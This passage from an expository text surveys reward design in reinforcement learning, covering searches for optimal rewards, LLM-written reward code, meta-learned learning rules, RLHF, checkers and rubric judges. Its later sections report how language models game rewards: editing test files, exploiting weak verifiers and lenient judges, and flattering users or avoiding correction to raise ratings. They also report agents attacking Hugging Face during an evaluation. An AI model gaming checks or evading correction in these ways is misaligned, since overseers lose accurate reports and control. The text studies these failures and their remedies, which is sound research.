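where $h$ is the height of the tip, between −1 and 1, and the line is at 0.5. This worked better than the designer's own goal at every setting except the one that gave the agent the coarsest picture of the arm. But each attempt ends when the tip crosses the line. An agent skilful enough to hold the tip between 0.1 and 0.5 would receive a positive reward at every step for as long as it did not finish, which is the same fault that sent the bicycle round in circles. The reward was safe in the experiment presumably because the agents weren't that good.

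Some evidence, though, suggests that a reward chosen for one world can work in another. Sorg and colleagues took the best reward from the dark room and used it in the world with the fan. The bird ate 78.2 worms per 1,000 steps, compared with 80.6 under the reward found for that world. A version with rounded numbers did well in both worlds. Penalising an agent for going where its model is unreliable could plausibly help in many places. But both worlds had the same bird and the same kind of flaw, and the experimenters call the result small and preliminary.

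The formula also needs a measure of fitness, $F$, before the search can begin, and Sorg says he assumes the designer knows what they want. In his example, someone rewards a self-driving car for arriving and penalises it for crashing, then finds that it drives on the hard shoulder. If $F$ counts only arrivals and crashes, a search for the optimal reward may find one that trains the car to use the shoulder even more efficiently. Separating the reward from the goal helps when an agent learns badly, but it doesn't correct a mistake in how the designer described the goal.

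Separating the reward from the goal makes the goal somewhat easier to write down. $F$ scores a whole life after it has ended, so it doesn't have to provide feedback the agent can learn from during that life. It can also depend on things the agent never observes, such as an inspector's opinion of the finished work.

In their textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise designers to use reward to tell a robot "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved". Barto also co-wrote the work on optimal rewards, which seems to break this rule by rewarding agents for drinking and opening boxes. Singh and colleagues still think the rule is good advice for a person who writes a reward by hand. They found their own rewards through an extensive search that tested each candidate against fitness, and few people would have guessed that the right penalty for thirst was 0.04.

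Such a search takes a lot of computation. Even for a 6-by-6 grid with two boxes, running 54,000 reward functions in 200 environments for 10,000 steps each takes 108 billion steps, not counting runs with different learning rates. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) proposes instead adjusting the reward during the agent's life, using the experience it gains.

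## Searching for reward functions and learning rules automatically

Adjusting the reward during one life is only one way to make the search cheaper. Most methods start a new agent for every reward function they try, which puts one loop inside another:

1. Propose a reward function.
2. Train a new agent on it for a fixed number of steps.
3. Score the agent by the outer criterion $F$, ignoring how much reward it collected.
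4. Use the scores so far to propose another reward function, and train again.

When the budget runs out, the designer keeps the reward function whose agent scored highest. Training the agents is the inner loop, and the rest of the search is the outer loop. Methods differ mainly in how they revise the reward function, which largely determines how many agents they have to train.

### What a search costs

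If the outer loop tries 100 reward functions in each of 50 rounds, it needs 5,000 training runs. At two hours each, they take 10,000 hours, or about 14 months on one machine. A hundred machines could finish in just over four days. Adding more machines wouldn't save much more time, because each round depends on the results of the previous one.

Two hours is a realistic time for a single evaluation on a simulated robot. According to Li, Tan and Wang (2026) in *Beyond Scripted Search*, one evaluation takes hours and a full search takes hundreds of hours.

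Luck also affects the scores, because two agents trained on the same reward rarely turn out equally well. Suppose 100 reward functions are equally good, and chance gives their scores a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest score will typically be 12 or 13 points above the average by chance alone. Training several more agents on the top-scoring reward function gives a fairer estimate but takes more computation.

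A reward function can be judged by how well the agent does over its whole life, as in the experiments with thirst and boxes, or only by the policy the agent ends up with. A reward function that leads to slow learning but a good final policy may score well only on the second measure. The robotics work described below scores the trained policy, since it doesn't matter how often a simulated hand drops a cup while learning.

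### Breeding reward functions

Singh and colleagues could try every reward function on their list because each one was a short table of numbers. With ten possible values per situation, a table for 4 situations has 10,000 versions, and a table for 20 situations has $10^{20}$.

Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the table with a small program that takes the agent's situation and returns a number. He searched for these programs with genetic programming, an evolutionary method that varies and selects programs, and tested the method on the grid with food and water. When the programs received only the agent's hunger and thirst, the best evolved reward beat the best one from the exhaustive search. The programs could return any value, whereas the exhaustive search was limited to a fixed set.

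Niekum then let the programs use the agent's position as well. This search did worse than the one without position until about the tenth generation, but then found slightly better rewards. Position may have helped because food and water are always in the corners. He also added two or four inputs that were random numbers, and they slowed the search relatively little. These are early results from one small world, but they suggest that evolution can select the relevant inputs without a designer's help.

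Like Ackley and Littman, other researchers evolved the evaluation rather than the reward. *Bridging Evolutionary Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called EQ that keeps a population of evaluation networks and trains one policy with each. The networks whose policies score highest become parents, and their offspring are copies with small random changes. EQ performed about as well at balancing an inverted pendulum as the usual way of learning an evaluation from experience.

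### Following the gradient through a lifetime

Evolutionary search shows which reward function scored better, but not how a small change to a reward function would have affected its score. When the agent's learning rule is differentiable, we can use calculus to find that effect.

Suppose an agent chooses between actions A and B, and picks A with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, where $\theta$ is its only weight. The designer wants A, so $F$ is the probability of A after training. The reward function pays $w$ for A and nothing for B. One average policy-gradient update changes the weight to

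$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,w\,p(1-p)$$

and gives a new probability $p'$. The effect of the reward on the designer's score is then

$$\frac{dF}{dw} = p'(1-p') \times \alpha\,p(1-p)$$

The right-hand factor is the effect of the reward on the weight, and the left-hand factor is the effect of the weight on the score. With $\theta = 0$, $w = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$, the product is $0.25 \times 0.25$, or about 0.06. Raising $w$ to 1 raises the score by about that much, from 0.50 to 0.56.

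A real agent makes thousands of updates, and each one depends on those before it. In *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, Dabney and Barto (2010) handle this by running a temporal-difference learner for a whole lifetime, then working backwards from the last step to the first to calculate how each reward affected the agent's total fitness. They adjust the rewards accordingly and start a new lifetime.

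In the world with two boxes, their search used 30 lives, compared with 10.8 million for the exhaustive search. The reward it found still had the highest total fitness in their tests, at 13,833, against 13,374 for the best reward from the exhaustive search and 11,847 for a simple handwritten one.

Despite that 3% lead, agents with the new reward ended up with a lower average. They ate faster at first, but the search had fitted the reward to only some of the environments, so they did very well in those and failed to learn in others. Dabney and Barto attribute this to their criterion, total fitness, which lets quick success in some environments make up for poor results elsewhere. A criterion based on the worst environment would have favoured a different reward.

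They also tested a possible misreading of the shaping theorem, which is to use the best policy's value function directly as the reward instead of as a potential. In a grid with three rooms, the agent did worse with this reward than with random negative rewards, apparently because it found a loop of highly rewarded states and stayed there. With the same function as a potential, the agent did very well, and the gradient search matched that result without having to solve the task first.

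When gradients are computed through a whole lifetime, an agent that never eats produces no gradient, so in the world with food and water Dabney and Barto had to change the rewards at random after such lives. The gradients also tend to vanish or blow up, because the calculation multiplies many factors together. Over 1,000 steps, a gradient multiplied by 0.99 at each step shrinks by a factor of about 23,000, while one multiplied by 1.01 grows by a factor of about 21,000.

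A common remedy is to truncate the calculation, tracing the effects of rewards over only the last $K$ steps. This saves time and memory but can give the wrong answer. In Sorg's fishing world, where learning to fish took about 12,000 steps, a gradient over only 1,000 steps would count the worms the agent gave up as bait but not the fish it caught much later. It would probably shift the reward function towards favouring worms, however long the agent lived.

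### Language models that write reward code

Genetic programming starts with random programs and changes them blindly. A language model can instead write a plausible reward function from a description of the task, because it has learned from a great deal of code and text. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes two early systems of this kind. Language to Rewards turned a person's request into a reward function that a robot controller could optimise. Text2Reward wrote whole reward programs and refined them with human feedback. On most of 17 tasks, its programs were at least as good as those written by experts.

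*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) put a language model, GPT-4, inside an evolutionary loop. GPT-4 received a task description and the simulator's code, and wrote 16 reward functions. The program trained an agent on each one and scored the agents by a given $F$, such as whether a robot hand had turned a cup. GPT-4 then received the round's best reward function, with a summary of how each of its terms had changed during training, and wrote 16 new versions.

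The batches protect against faulty code. If half of the model's programs failed to run, the chance of all 16 failing would be 1 in 65,536. The summary helps because a low score alone doesn't show which part of a reward caused it.

One of the examples shows what revision can fix. The task was to turn an object to a target orientation, and an early version of the reward included the distance from the fingertips to the object as a bonus, so the hand gained by moving away. A later version replaced this with a term that shrinks with distance. It also included a penalty for spinning the object too fast, which for speeds $v$ above a limit $v_0$ was

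$$0.2\,e^{-5(v - v_0)}$$

This penalty is largest just above the limit and falls almost to zero once the object spins one unit faster, so it hardly discourages fast spinning. Selection can keep a term like this because reward functions are chosen only by the trained agent's score. A reward function that people can read may still contain errors nobody has noticed.

For each task, Ma and colleagues ran five rounds of 16 candidate reward functions and repeated the search five times, for a total of 400. Over 29 tasks this comes to as many as 11,600 training runs, which was practical only because the simulator ran very quickly on graphics processors. They report that the resulting rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of the tasks. This figure seems to include ties, because in their detailed results the rewards were better than or about equal to the experts' on 24 of the 29 tasks.

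The team made the comparison carefully, training five new agents on each final reward and using training settings that others had tuned for the experts' rewards. But they compared the winner of a large search with the single reward supplied for each task. The result therefore supports the whole procedure more than it shows how good GPT-4's first attempts were.

### Better ways to use the scores

Later systems mostly keep this loop and change how the language model uses earlier results. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, object that Eureka builds only on the best reward function from the latest round, and so may get stuck with one that can't improve much. Their system arranges all the reward functions in a tree, with each one branching off from the one it revises. It usually extends promising branches but sometimes tries neglected ones. The model may change a reward function's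 terms or their weights, borrow from other high-scoring ones, or write something deliberately different. *$R^2E$* (2026) instead gives several copies of the language model different roles.

Gao and colleagues report that their system outperformed earlier ones across 17 tasks. Li and colleagues got a different ranking when they compared six systems on ten tasks for a pair of robot hands. Every system used the same language model and could try 128 reward functions per task.

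| System | How it chooses what to build on | Average success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No search | Uses success itself as the reward | 1.4 |
| R* | The best so far, or a cross between two good ones | 64.0 |
| REvolve | A population, selected by score | 65.5 |
| RF-Agent | A tree of earlier attempts | 70.7 |
| ShinkaEvolve | High-scoring programs from an archive | 74.1 |
| Eureka | The best of the last batch | 79.2 |
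| ARBO | The model decides for itself | 91.8 |

Eureka, the oldest and simplest of these searches, came second. The three newer systems built specifically for rewards all did worse, so more elaborate selection doesn't guarantee a better search. Success rates also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. RF-Agent succeeded 99% of the time with a kettle but 17% at stacking blocks, where ShinkaEvolve reached 92%.

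In ARBO, Li and colleagues' own system, the language model works as an agent with access to every earlier reward function, score, training curve and error message. It keeps notes on what may have gone wrong and selects which records to read before it writes the next batch. In runs of a tree search on seven of the tasks, 77% of the reward functions neither improved on the best so far nor appeared in a later prompt, so the model could not use them when writing later ones.

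The agent can't run the scoring program or edit its log. This seems wise, because an agent that could edit the log might raise its scores without improving any reward function. The agent also follows a fixed schedule for starting afresh when progress stalls.

ARBO's advantage depended on the task and the model. On a power-grid task with little feedback, it scored 2.9 times the average of the other systems. On traffic signals, where delays provide feedback at every step, all the systems finished at about the same level. With a language model that did not reason before answering, ARBO achieved almost nothing.

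If even 128 training runs are too many, a designer can leave out the inner training loop. The system in *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) calls a language model after each robot trial instead of after a full training run. The paper describes this approach as faster and requiring much less computation, but less effective on tasks that benefit from long training.

### Discovering the learning rule

All these searches keep the learning rule fixed and vary the reward. The outer loop can instead vary the learning rule, which means changing the agent $A$ rather than $r$ in the formula for the optimal reward.

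Training usually reduces a number called the loss, whose formula largely determines how an agent learns. *Learning to Optimize for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) begins its history of learned rules with a loss function that Houthooft and colleagues learned in 2018. In 2022, Lu and colleagues used evolution strategies to search for rules within a known family.

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) describes a search for an entire learning rule, including what an agent should predict. Temporal-difference learners predict their return because researchers decided that this would be useful. The DeepMind team left the meaning of the predictions open, and the search found an alternative to value functions. Although the rule was learned only in toy environments, agents that used it learned to play Atari games to some extent.

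Five years later, a larger version, DiscoRL, appeared in *Nature*. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) explain how it works on the project's web page, *disco rl*. Each agent has a policy and makes extra predictions that have no meaning at first. A second neural network, the meta-network, uses the agent's predictions and rewards to define the loss for both the policy and the predictions. The meta-network starts with random weights, so the first agents learn by a random rule.

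Many agents share the meta-network, each in its own environment. The outer loop estimates how well they perform and calculates a meta-gradient, which shows how to change the meta-network so that agents trained with it would perform better. The idea is the same as Dabney and Barto's gradient, except that it adjusts a whole learning rule. Storing every step of learning would take too much memory, so the program recalculates some steps when it needs them.

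The team used two sets of environments for discovery:

| Rule | Environments used to discover it | New environments used to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Disco57 | 57 Atari games | ProcGen, DMLab-30, Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |
| Disco103 | The Atari games, ProcGen and DMLab-30 | Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |

ProcGen is a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30 is a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds. Crafter is a survival game, NetHack is a dungeon game, and Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle.

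According to Oh and colleagues, DiscoRL beat or rivalled the best existing methods on several of these benchmarks. It also worked for agents with many more weights and much more training data than those used for discovery. Some of the predictions turned out to signal upcoming large rewards, and others signalled how uncertain the agent's choices would soon be.

Results in new environments matter most, because a rule discovered on Atari games might work only on Atari games. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) reports that the rule Disco103 matched or surpassed human-designed methods on Atari, ProcGen and Crafter, but only Crafter was new to the rule. More varied training environments seem to help, since performance rose with their number, diversity and complexity. The same paper describes a problem that adding more single-player games may not solve. When two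 agents learn together, every change in one alters what the other experiences, so a rule that works for a single agent may be unsuitable.

Discovering a learning rule takes a lot of training, but it has to be done only once. *GREMLIN* (2026) reports that discovering Disco57 took about 600 million steps in each of the 57 games, or 34.2 billion in total. That is 171 times the longest lifetime of DiscoRL's agents, which was 200 million steps. Anyone can then train new agents with the finished rule, whereas Eureka has to search again for every task.

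*GREMLIN* used the same procedure with about 225 million steps, less than a hundredth of that total. Its agents lived for 100,000 to 1 million steps and received short lists of numbers instead of images. To stop any one agent from dominating, the program shrank every meta-gradient larger than 1. This limits gradients that grow too large but can't restore those that have vanished. Short lives also raise the problem from the fishing world, because the outer loop may favour a rule that learns quickly and then stops improving. The evaluation could reveal this because it trained new agents for 4 million steps.

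Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, say there is a severe lack of comparisons between different ways of meta-learning these algorithms. Without more of these comparisons, it is hard to tell how much of DiscoRL's success comes from the meta-gradient and how much from the scale of the search.

### Choosing the outer criterion

A better learning rule doesn't help anyone choose a reward. DiscoRL's outer loop improved how well agents did at the games they were given, so an agent that uses the resulting rule may become better at collecting a badly chosen reward.

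Even when an algorithm searches for the reward, a person still has to choose $F$. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) points out that Eureka relies on performance measures someone defined beforehand. An algorithm could search for $F$ too, but that search would need its own criterion, as in Batali and Grundy's regress.

The search can use an $F$ that agents can't learn from. For the robot hands, $F$ recorded only success or failure. Agents learned almost nothing when this was their reward, but it was enough to guide the search.

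But a mistake in $F$ is more likely to affect the result when a search tries many reward functions. Suppose that 1 in 100 plausible reward functions produces an agent that scores well on $F$ in a way the designer would reject. A designer who writes one reward function by hand has a 1% chance of producing such an agent. A search that tries 128 has a 72% chance of producing at least one, and if that agent has the highest score, the search will select its reward function.

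Li and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. A robot may get a high score by moving unnaturally, and someone has to watch it to find out, because the scores and training curves that their language model reads won't show it. Ma and colleagues let people describe what they disliked about a robot's behaviour, and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly. A person's judgement then replaces the formula as the outer criterion, but the person has to look at the results of every round.

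## Rewards for training language models, and how they are gamed

A language model in training writes far more answers than anyone could read, so its designer needs a reward that doesn't require a person to look at each one. In 2026 that reward usually comes from a model of people's preferences, a program that checks answers, or a second language model that grades them against a list of criteria.

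### Learning from comparisons

Few people could write a formula for a helpful answer, but most can say which of two answers they find more helpful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback turns these choices into a reward. People compare pairs of answers to the same question, and a neural network called a reward model learns to score answers in a way that fits their choices. The usual formula gives the probability that someone prefers answer A, with score $r_A$, to answer B, with score $r_B$:

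$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because only the difference counts. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. If 90 people out of 100 chose A, the best difference is $\log(90/10)$, or about 2.2. The score of each answer the language model writes is then used as the model's reward.

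The scores measure how widely people agree rather than how much the difference matters. Suppose 90% of people prefer an answer with a friendly opening, and 60% prefer an answer that warns about a dangerous combination of drugs, because the other 40% don't notice the warning. The opening adds 2.2 to the score and the warning only 0.4. The scores also don't reflect anything the people comparing answers couldn't judge, such as a subtle error in a proof or whether the advice worked.

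The score can also become less reliable as training goes on. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Leo Gao and colleagues, who trained a language model on one reward model's score and used a second reward model as the standard of quality. Beyond a certain point, further training lowered the score the second model gave.

Preference models are still useful for qualities that a program can't check. A program can check whether an answer keeps to a word limit, but not whether it does what the user wanted. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes systems that use a preference model alongside the program to judge the latter, which takes extra memory and computation throughout training.

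### Checking the answer

Mathematics and programming allow a simpler reward. A program compares the model's final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code on tests, and typically gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. According to *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), it has driven the recent progress of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) adds image tasks with definite answers, such as reading text and counting objects.

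A checker that examines only the final answer can't establish whether the reasoning was valid. Tests for code cover only the inputs that somebody thought to include. Suppose a function should return the larger of two numbers, and the tests try (1, 2), (3, 5) and (0, 4). A function that always returns the second number passes all three. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) warns of another defect in some checkers, which is that they accept a program's printed output as evidence that the program works.

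Some checkers use a language model to decide whether an answer is right. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) cites a finding that these models accept non-word symbols and stock phrases that introduce reasoning as correct answers.

These gaps are common. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites an audit of two public collections of programming tasks, in which 25% to 28.5% of the tasks examined accepted at least one wrong solution.

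### Marking against a rubric

A medical question may have many good answers, and no program can recognise them all. A designer can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria with weights, and have a language model judge whether an answer meets each one. If $s_k$ is 1 when the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight, a common form of the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

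*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that an automatic checker is the special case with a single criterion.

Suppose someone asks a language model about sudden chest pain, and a rubric is used to score the answer. The rubric gives 5 points for telling them to call an ambulance, and 2 points each for listing possible causes, asking about medicines, explaining the likely tests and using plain language. An answer that does everything except mention the ambulance scores 8/13, or 0.62, while one that only tells them to call an ambulance scores 0.38. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this as a source of reward hacking, because a model can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. A designer can prevent some of this by grouping criteria, so that an answer earns the group's points only if it meets all of them.

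Researchers use rubrics mainly for open questions in fields such as medicine and science, but also to support checkers. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that used checkers for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open questions, and found that the combination worked better than either alone. The survey also describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise faulty steps even when the final answer is right.

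### How training finds the gaps

A sensible reward matches the designer's goal on most ordinary answers, but training makes high-scoring answers more common, including those that score highly by mistake.

Suppose a checker accepts every correct program and also one kind of wrong program, which the untrained model writes 1% of the time. Suppose also that training raises the probability of every accepted program by the same factor until the model writes only accepted programs. The table shows the result for an easy task and a hard one.

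| Task | Correct, before training | Wrong but accepted, before | Correct, after training | Wrong but accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 1% | 98% | 2% |
| Hard | 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 91% |

Before training, the checker was right about 99% of programs for both tasks. After training, the same checker was wrong about 91% of programs for the hard task. Its accuracy on ordinary programs is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy during training, especially on tasks that the model rarely solves.

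More training on the same reward won't fix this. With GRPO, once the checker accepts every answer to a question, no answer has an advantage. In a task from *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the model must replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, following a rule in the question, but the checker looks only at the last pair. A model that guesses has a 1 in 4 chance of getting the last pair right and a 1 in 4,096 chance of getting the whole answer right, but both results earn the same reward.

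Random errors in a checker do less damage than consistent ones. If a checker reverses its verdict at random 15% of the time, a correct program earns 0.85 on average and a wrong one earns 0.15, so training still favours the correct program. Zhang cites experiments by Plesner and colleagues in which about this much random error only slightly reduced models' performance. But a weak set of tests accepts the same wrong program every time, so that program earns the full reward of 1.

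### Wrong programs that pass the tests

Zhang tested the effect of consistent errors by training a model with 1.5 billion weights on 250 programming tasks. In five runs, the model earned its reward by passing the original tests, about three per task. In another five, it had to pass a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Each run lasted 400 steps, and both sets of runs used the same tasks, random seeds and amount of computation.

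Programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set raised the reward in the first runs by about 8 percentage points. Zhang audited all 2,821 of these programs and found that 48% contained real bugs. In two other families of models, the shares with real bugs were 45% and 63%.

Despite this, the models trained on the original tests did almost as well on new tasks. Those trained on the larger set were ahead by 0.2 percentage points, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75. The share of wrongly accepted programs in the model's output stayed about the same from the first training steps, and the untrained model already wrote programs with the same wrong outputs. Zhang concludes that the model was probably repeating its existing errors rather than learning to exploit the tests. The main harm was that a designer who relied on the training reward would have overrated the model.

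A check that takes little compute could have predicted which tasks would give the most undeserved reward. Before training, Zhang had the model write 16 programs per task and counted those that passed only the original tests. This count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the undeserved reward each task later gave. Zhang makes no claims about larger models or longer training.

*Wrong the Same Way* describes a wider disagreement about whether hacking comes from the untrained model or training amplifies it. Both are true in the hard-task example, where the untrained model already wrote the wrong program and training made it dominant. To find out which matters more in a given case, researchers have to sample the model before training, as Zhang did.

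*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports a case that looks more like learned exploitation. The task was to find a rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Some models instead listed the direction of each train, which satisfied a checker that tested only those trains. Helff and colleagues found this in models trained with checkers, such as GPT-5 and Olmo3, but not in GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, which were not trained that way. The two groups of models differ in other ways too, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that training with checkers was the cause. A better checker could change the details of the puzzle but keep its structure, so that a list would fail and a genuine rule would still work.

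### Judges that give too much credit

Grading errors grew during training in an experiment with rubrics. For *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on medical and scientific questions. One language model judged the answers to provide the reward, and a panel of three stronger models marked them again for comparison. Every 25 steps, the team measured the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected.

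| | Weaker judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Stronger judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 83% | 92% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 76% | 92% |
| New credit that the panel rejected, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| New credit that the panel rejected, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

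With the weaker judge, the reward kept rising after the panel's score levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with this judge scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end of training.

The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for claims that were not in the answer, or accepted statements that were on the right topic but missed the specific point. The weaker judge made about seven times as many mistakes, but the proportions were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. As in Zhang's result, training produced more errors of the same kinds rather than new kinds.

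A better judge can't correct a rubric that leaves something out. Even when the model was trained with the stronger judge, judges with a rubric preferred it to the original model, while judges without one preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect this happened because many criteria test only whether an answer includes something, which encourages long answers with many claims.

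The panel also consists of language models and may share some of the judges' blind spots. Its members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, so the panel is a reasonable but expensive standard. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper warning sign. They had the model write answers while it could see the rubric, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. This gap shrinks as the model learns what the rubric requires. With the weaker judge, the gap reached its minimum within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the reward itself did not reveal a problem.

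To study reward hacking, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave a judge known biases so they could identify when a model began to exploit them (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*). As a remedy, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some of a rubric's criteria at each step, which makes it harder for a model to tailor its answers to one fixed list.

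### Changing the test instead of passing it

Language models increasingly work with files and tools, so they can sometimes access the code that scores them. In Countdown-Code, a model is supposed to solve an arithmetic problem, but it can also earn the reward by editing the test file. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) measures this hacking as the difference between the reward from the editable test and that from an untouched copy.

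That paper's remedy adds a second reward, for resembling human demonstrations, given by a network that learns to distinguish them from the model's work. Although 10% of the demonstrations contained the hack, the model rarely cheated and solved nearly as many problems as one trained on the untouched test. The remedy depends on most of the demonstrations being good. If the demonstrators usually edited the test, a model that resembled them would edit it too.

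Editing a test may affect a model's behaviour more widely than writing a buggy program that happens to pass. A study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which Anthropic published in November 2025 and both Zhang and *Wrong the Same Way* cite, found that reward hacking learned in production training can generalise into broader misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the designers' intentions outside the tasks where the hacking began. Zhang suggests that this effect depends on the hack being a form of cheating, which an honest mistake in a program is not, but Zhang's experiment didn't test this. If the explanation is right, two models with equally inflated rewards could differ greatly in safety.

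*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is a report from the evaluation organisation METR on OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation. It found that the agents were strongly interested in how the evaluation scored them.

A model can earn a high reward while failing at the intended goal, even without access to the scoring code. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) used text versions of small grid worlds, where the agent could see its reward but not a separate safety score. Leading models often earned a high reward but a poor safety score without any training on the task. Further reinforcement learning didn't correct this in models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion weights. These models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy early, and they settled on it before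 trying the safe one.

### Rewards from measured consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) object to rewards from human judges for a different reason. When an expert scores a cake recipe without anyone baking it, the reward reflects the expert's expectations. If an agent invents a recipe that is better than the expert realises, it gets no credit. They think such rewards prevent agents from going far beyond what people already know.

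They propose "grounded" rewards, which measure what happens after the agent acts. People could eat the cake and report whether they liked it. A tutoring agent could learn from exam results, and an agent that designs materials could learn from their measured or simulated strength. People still provide some of these signals, but they report what happened instead of predicting it.

Silver repeats the argument from *Reward is enough* that an agent might become broadly intelligent by maximising just one such signal. But he and Sutton accept that this wouldn't give users an agent they could direct. They therefore suggest a neural network that combines many signals into one reward according to the user's goal, and adjusts the combination when the user is dissatisfied.

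Suppose a user asks to get fitter, and the network starts by giving 1 point for every 1,000 steps walked and 1 point for every hour of sleep.

| Week | Steps | Hours of sleep | Reward at first | Reward after sleep counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 70,000 | 42 | 112 | 154 |
| Rested | 50,000 | 56 | 106 | 162 |

At first the agent prefers the busy week. If the user complains of exhaustion, the network can double the weight on sleep, and the agent will then prefer the week with more sleep. The user's satisfaction guides the outer loop, and the measured signals guide the inner loop. This arrangement closely resembles the search for an optimal reward, with satisfaction in place of fitness. Silver and Sutton cite earlier work by Singh and Barto on intrinsic rewards.

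A grounded reward isn't limited by what an expert knows, but it can still be gamed. Tests for code are grounded, because they record what happens when a computer runs the program, yet wrong programs still pass them. A fitness agent rewarded for the user's step count would earn the same reward if the user attached the step counter to a dog. Adjusting the weights on the available signals helps only if some combination of them matches what the user wants.

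The outer loop has a similar weakness, because an agent could raise measured satisfaction by flattering users, hiding bad news or pressing them for better ratings. An agent that learns directly from the ratings has an incentive to do this. If the ratings only adjust the weights, the incentive is less direct, but the network may still learn to favour signals that rise when users are misinformed.

Silver and Sutton reply that people can correct a bad reward as they go. In their example, an agent told to make paperclips would receive a new reward once people showed concern, long before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set for one another when somebody games the system, and admit that correcting rewards this way offers "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

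This answer works well for harm that people notice early and can undo. Designers already do this, for example when they penalise a simulated cyclist for riding away from its goal. It works less well for the agents Silver and Sutton have in mind, which would act on their own for months or years. They acknowledge that such agents leave people fewer opportunities to intervene. An agent that plans far ahead might also foresee a correction that would reduce its reward, and try to avoid it.

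Grounded rewards can also arrive very late. The chapter gives the example of an agent that learns to reduce global warming from measurements of carbon dioxide. A policy might take years to affect these measurements, and so many other causes would affect them that the agent could hardly tell what its own actions had done. Silver and Sutton think the slowness of real-world experience might limit how quickly AI could improve itself. It would also tempt designers to use a faster substitute, such as a computer model's prediction, which would again risk rewarding something that only looks good in advance.

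The blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* welcomes grounded signals but argues that the chapter neglects how much people learn from one another through language. A student who fails an exam learns more from a teacher's explanation than from the mark. Silver and Sutton count conversation as part of an agent's experience, so the agent could hear the explanation. But under their proposal, it would still need a later reward to learn whether following the explanation had helped.

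## Whether trained systems pursue what they were selected for

Even if an agent could earn reward only by achieving the designer's goal, training would select only for behaviour that earned reward during training. The trained system might not pursue the reward, or the designer's goal, in new situations. The best-known argument for this possibility comes from human evolution.

### The argument from evolution

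The argument has two premises:

1. Natural selection favoured genes that led their carriers, or their carriers' relatives, to reproduce more.
2. People mostly pursue food, warmth, sex and status rather than reproduction as such.

A process can therefore select by one criterion and produce creatures that pursue something else. So a machine trained to score highly on a criterion need not pursue it.

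The first premise is standard biology. The second owes much to John Tooby and Leda Cosmides (1992), who argue in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* that organisms are "adaptation-executers" rather than maximisers of fitness. An adaptation is an inherited mechanism that spread because it helped ancestors reproduce. Selection shaped these mechanisms long ago and can't adjust one person's behaviour to suit their circumstances. The mechanisms simply respond to whatever conditions the person meets. To explain why Susan salts her eggs, Tooby and Cosmides ask what taste for salt she inherited, and how that taste suited her ancestors' need for salt and their chances of finding it, rather than how the salt will increase her fitness.

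They accept that some inherited mechanisms seek specific goals, such as "stay warm" or "protect your infant", but think a goal like "maximize your fitness" is probably impossible to build into any computational system. The agents in the world with five families come close to a counterexample, but only because a program counted their living relatives for them.

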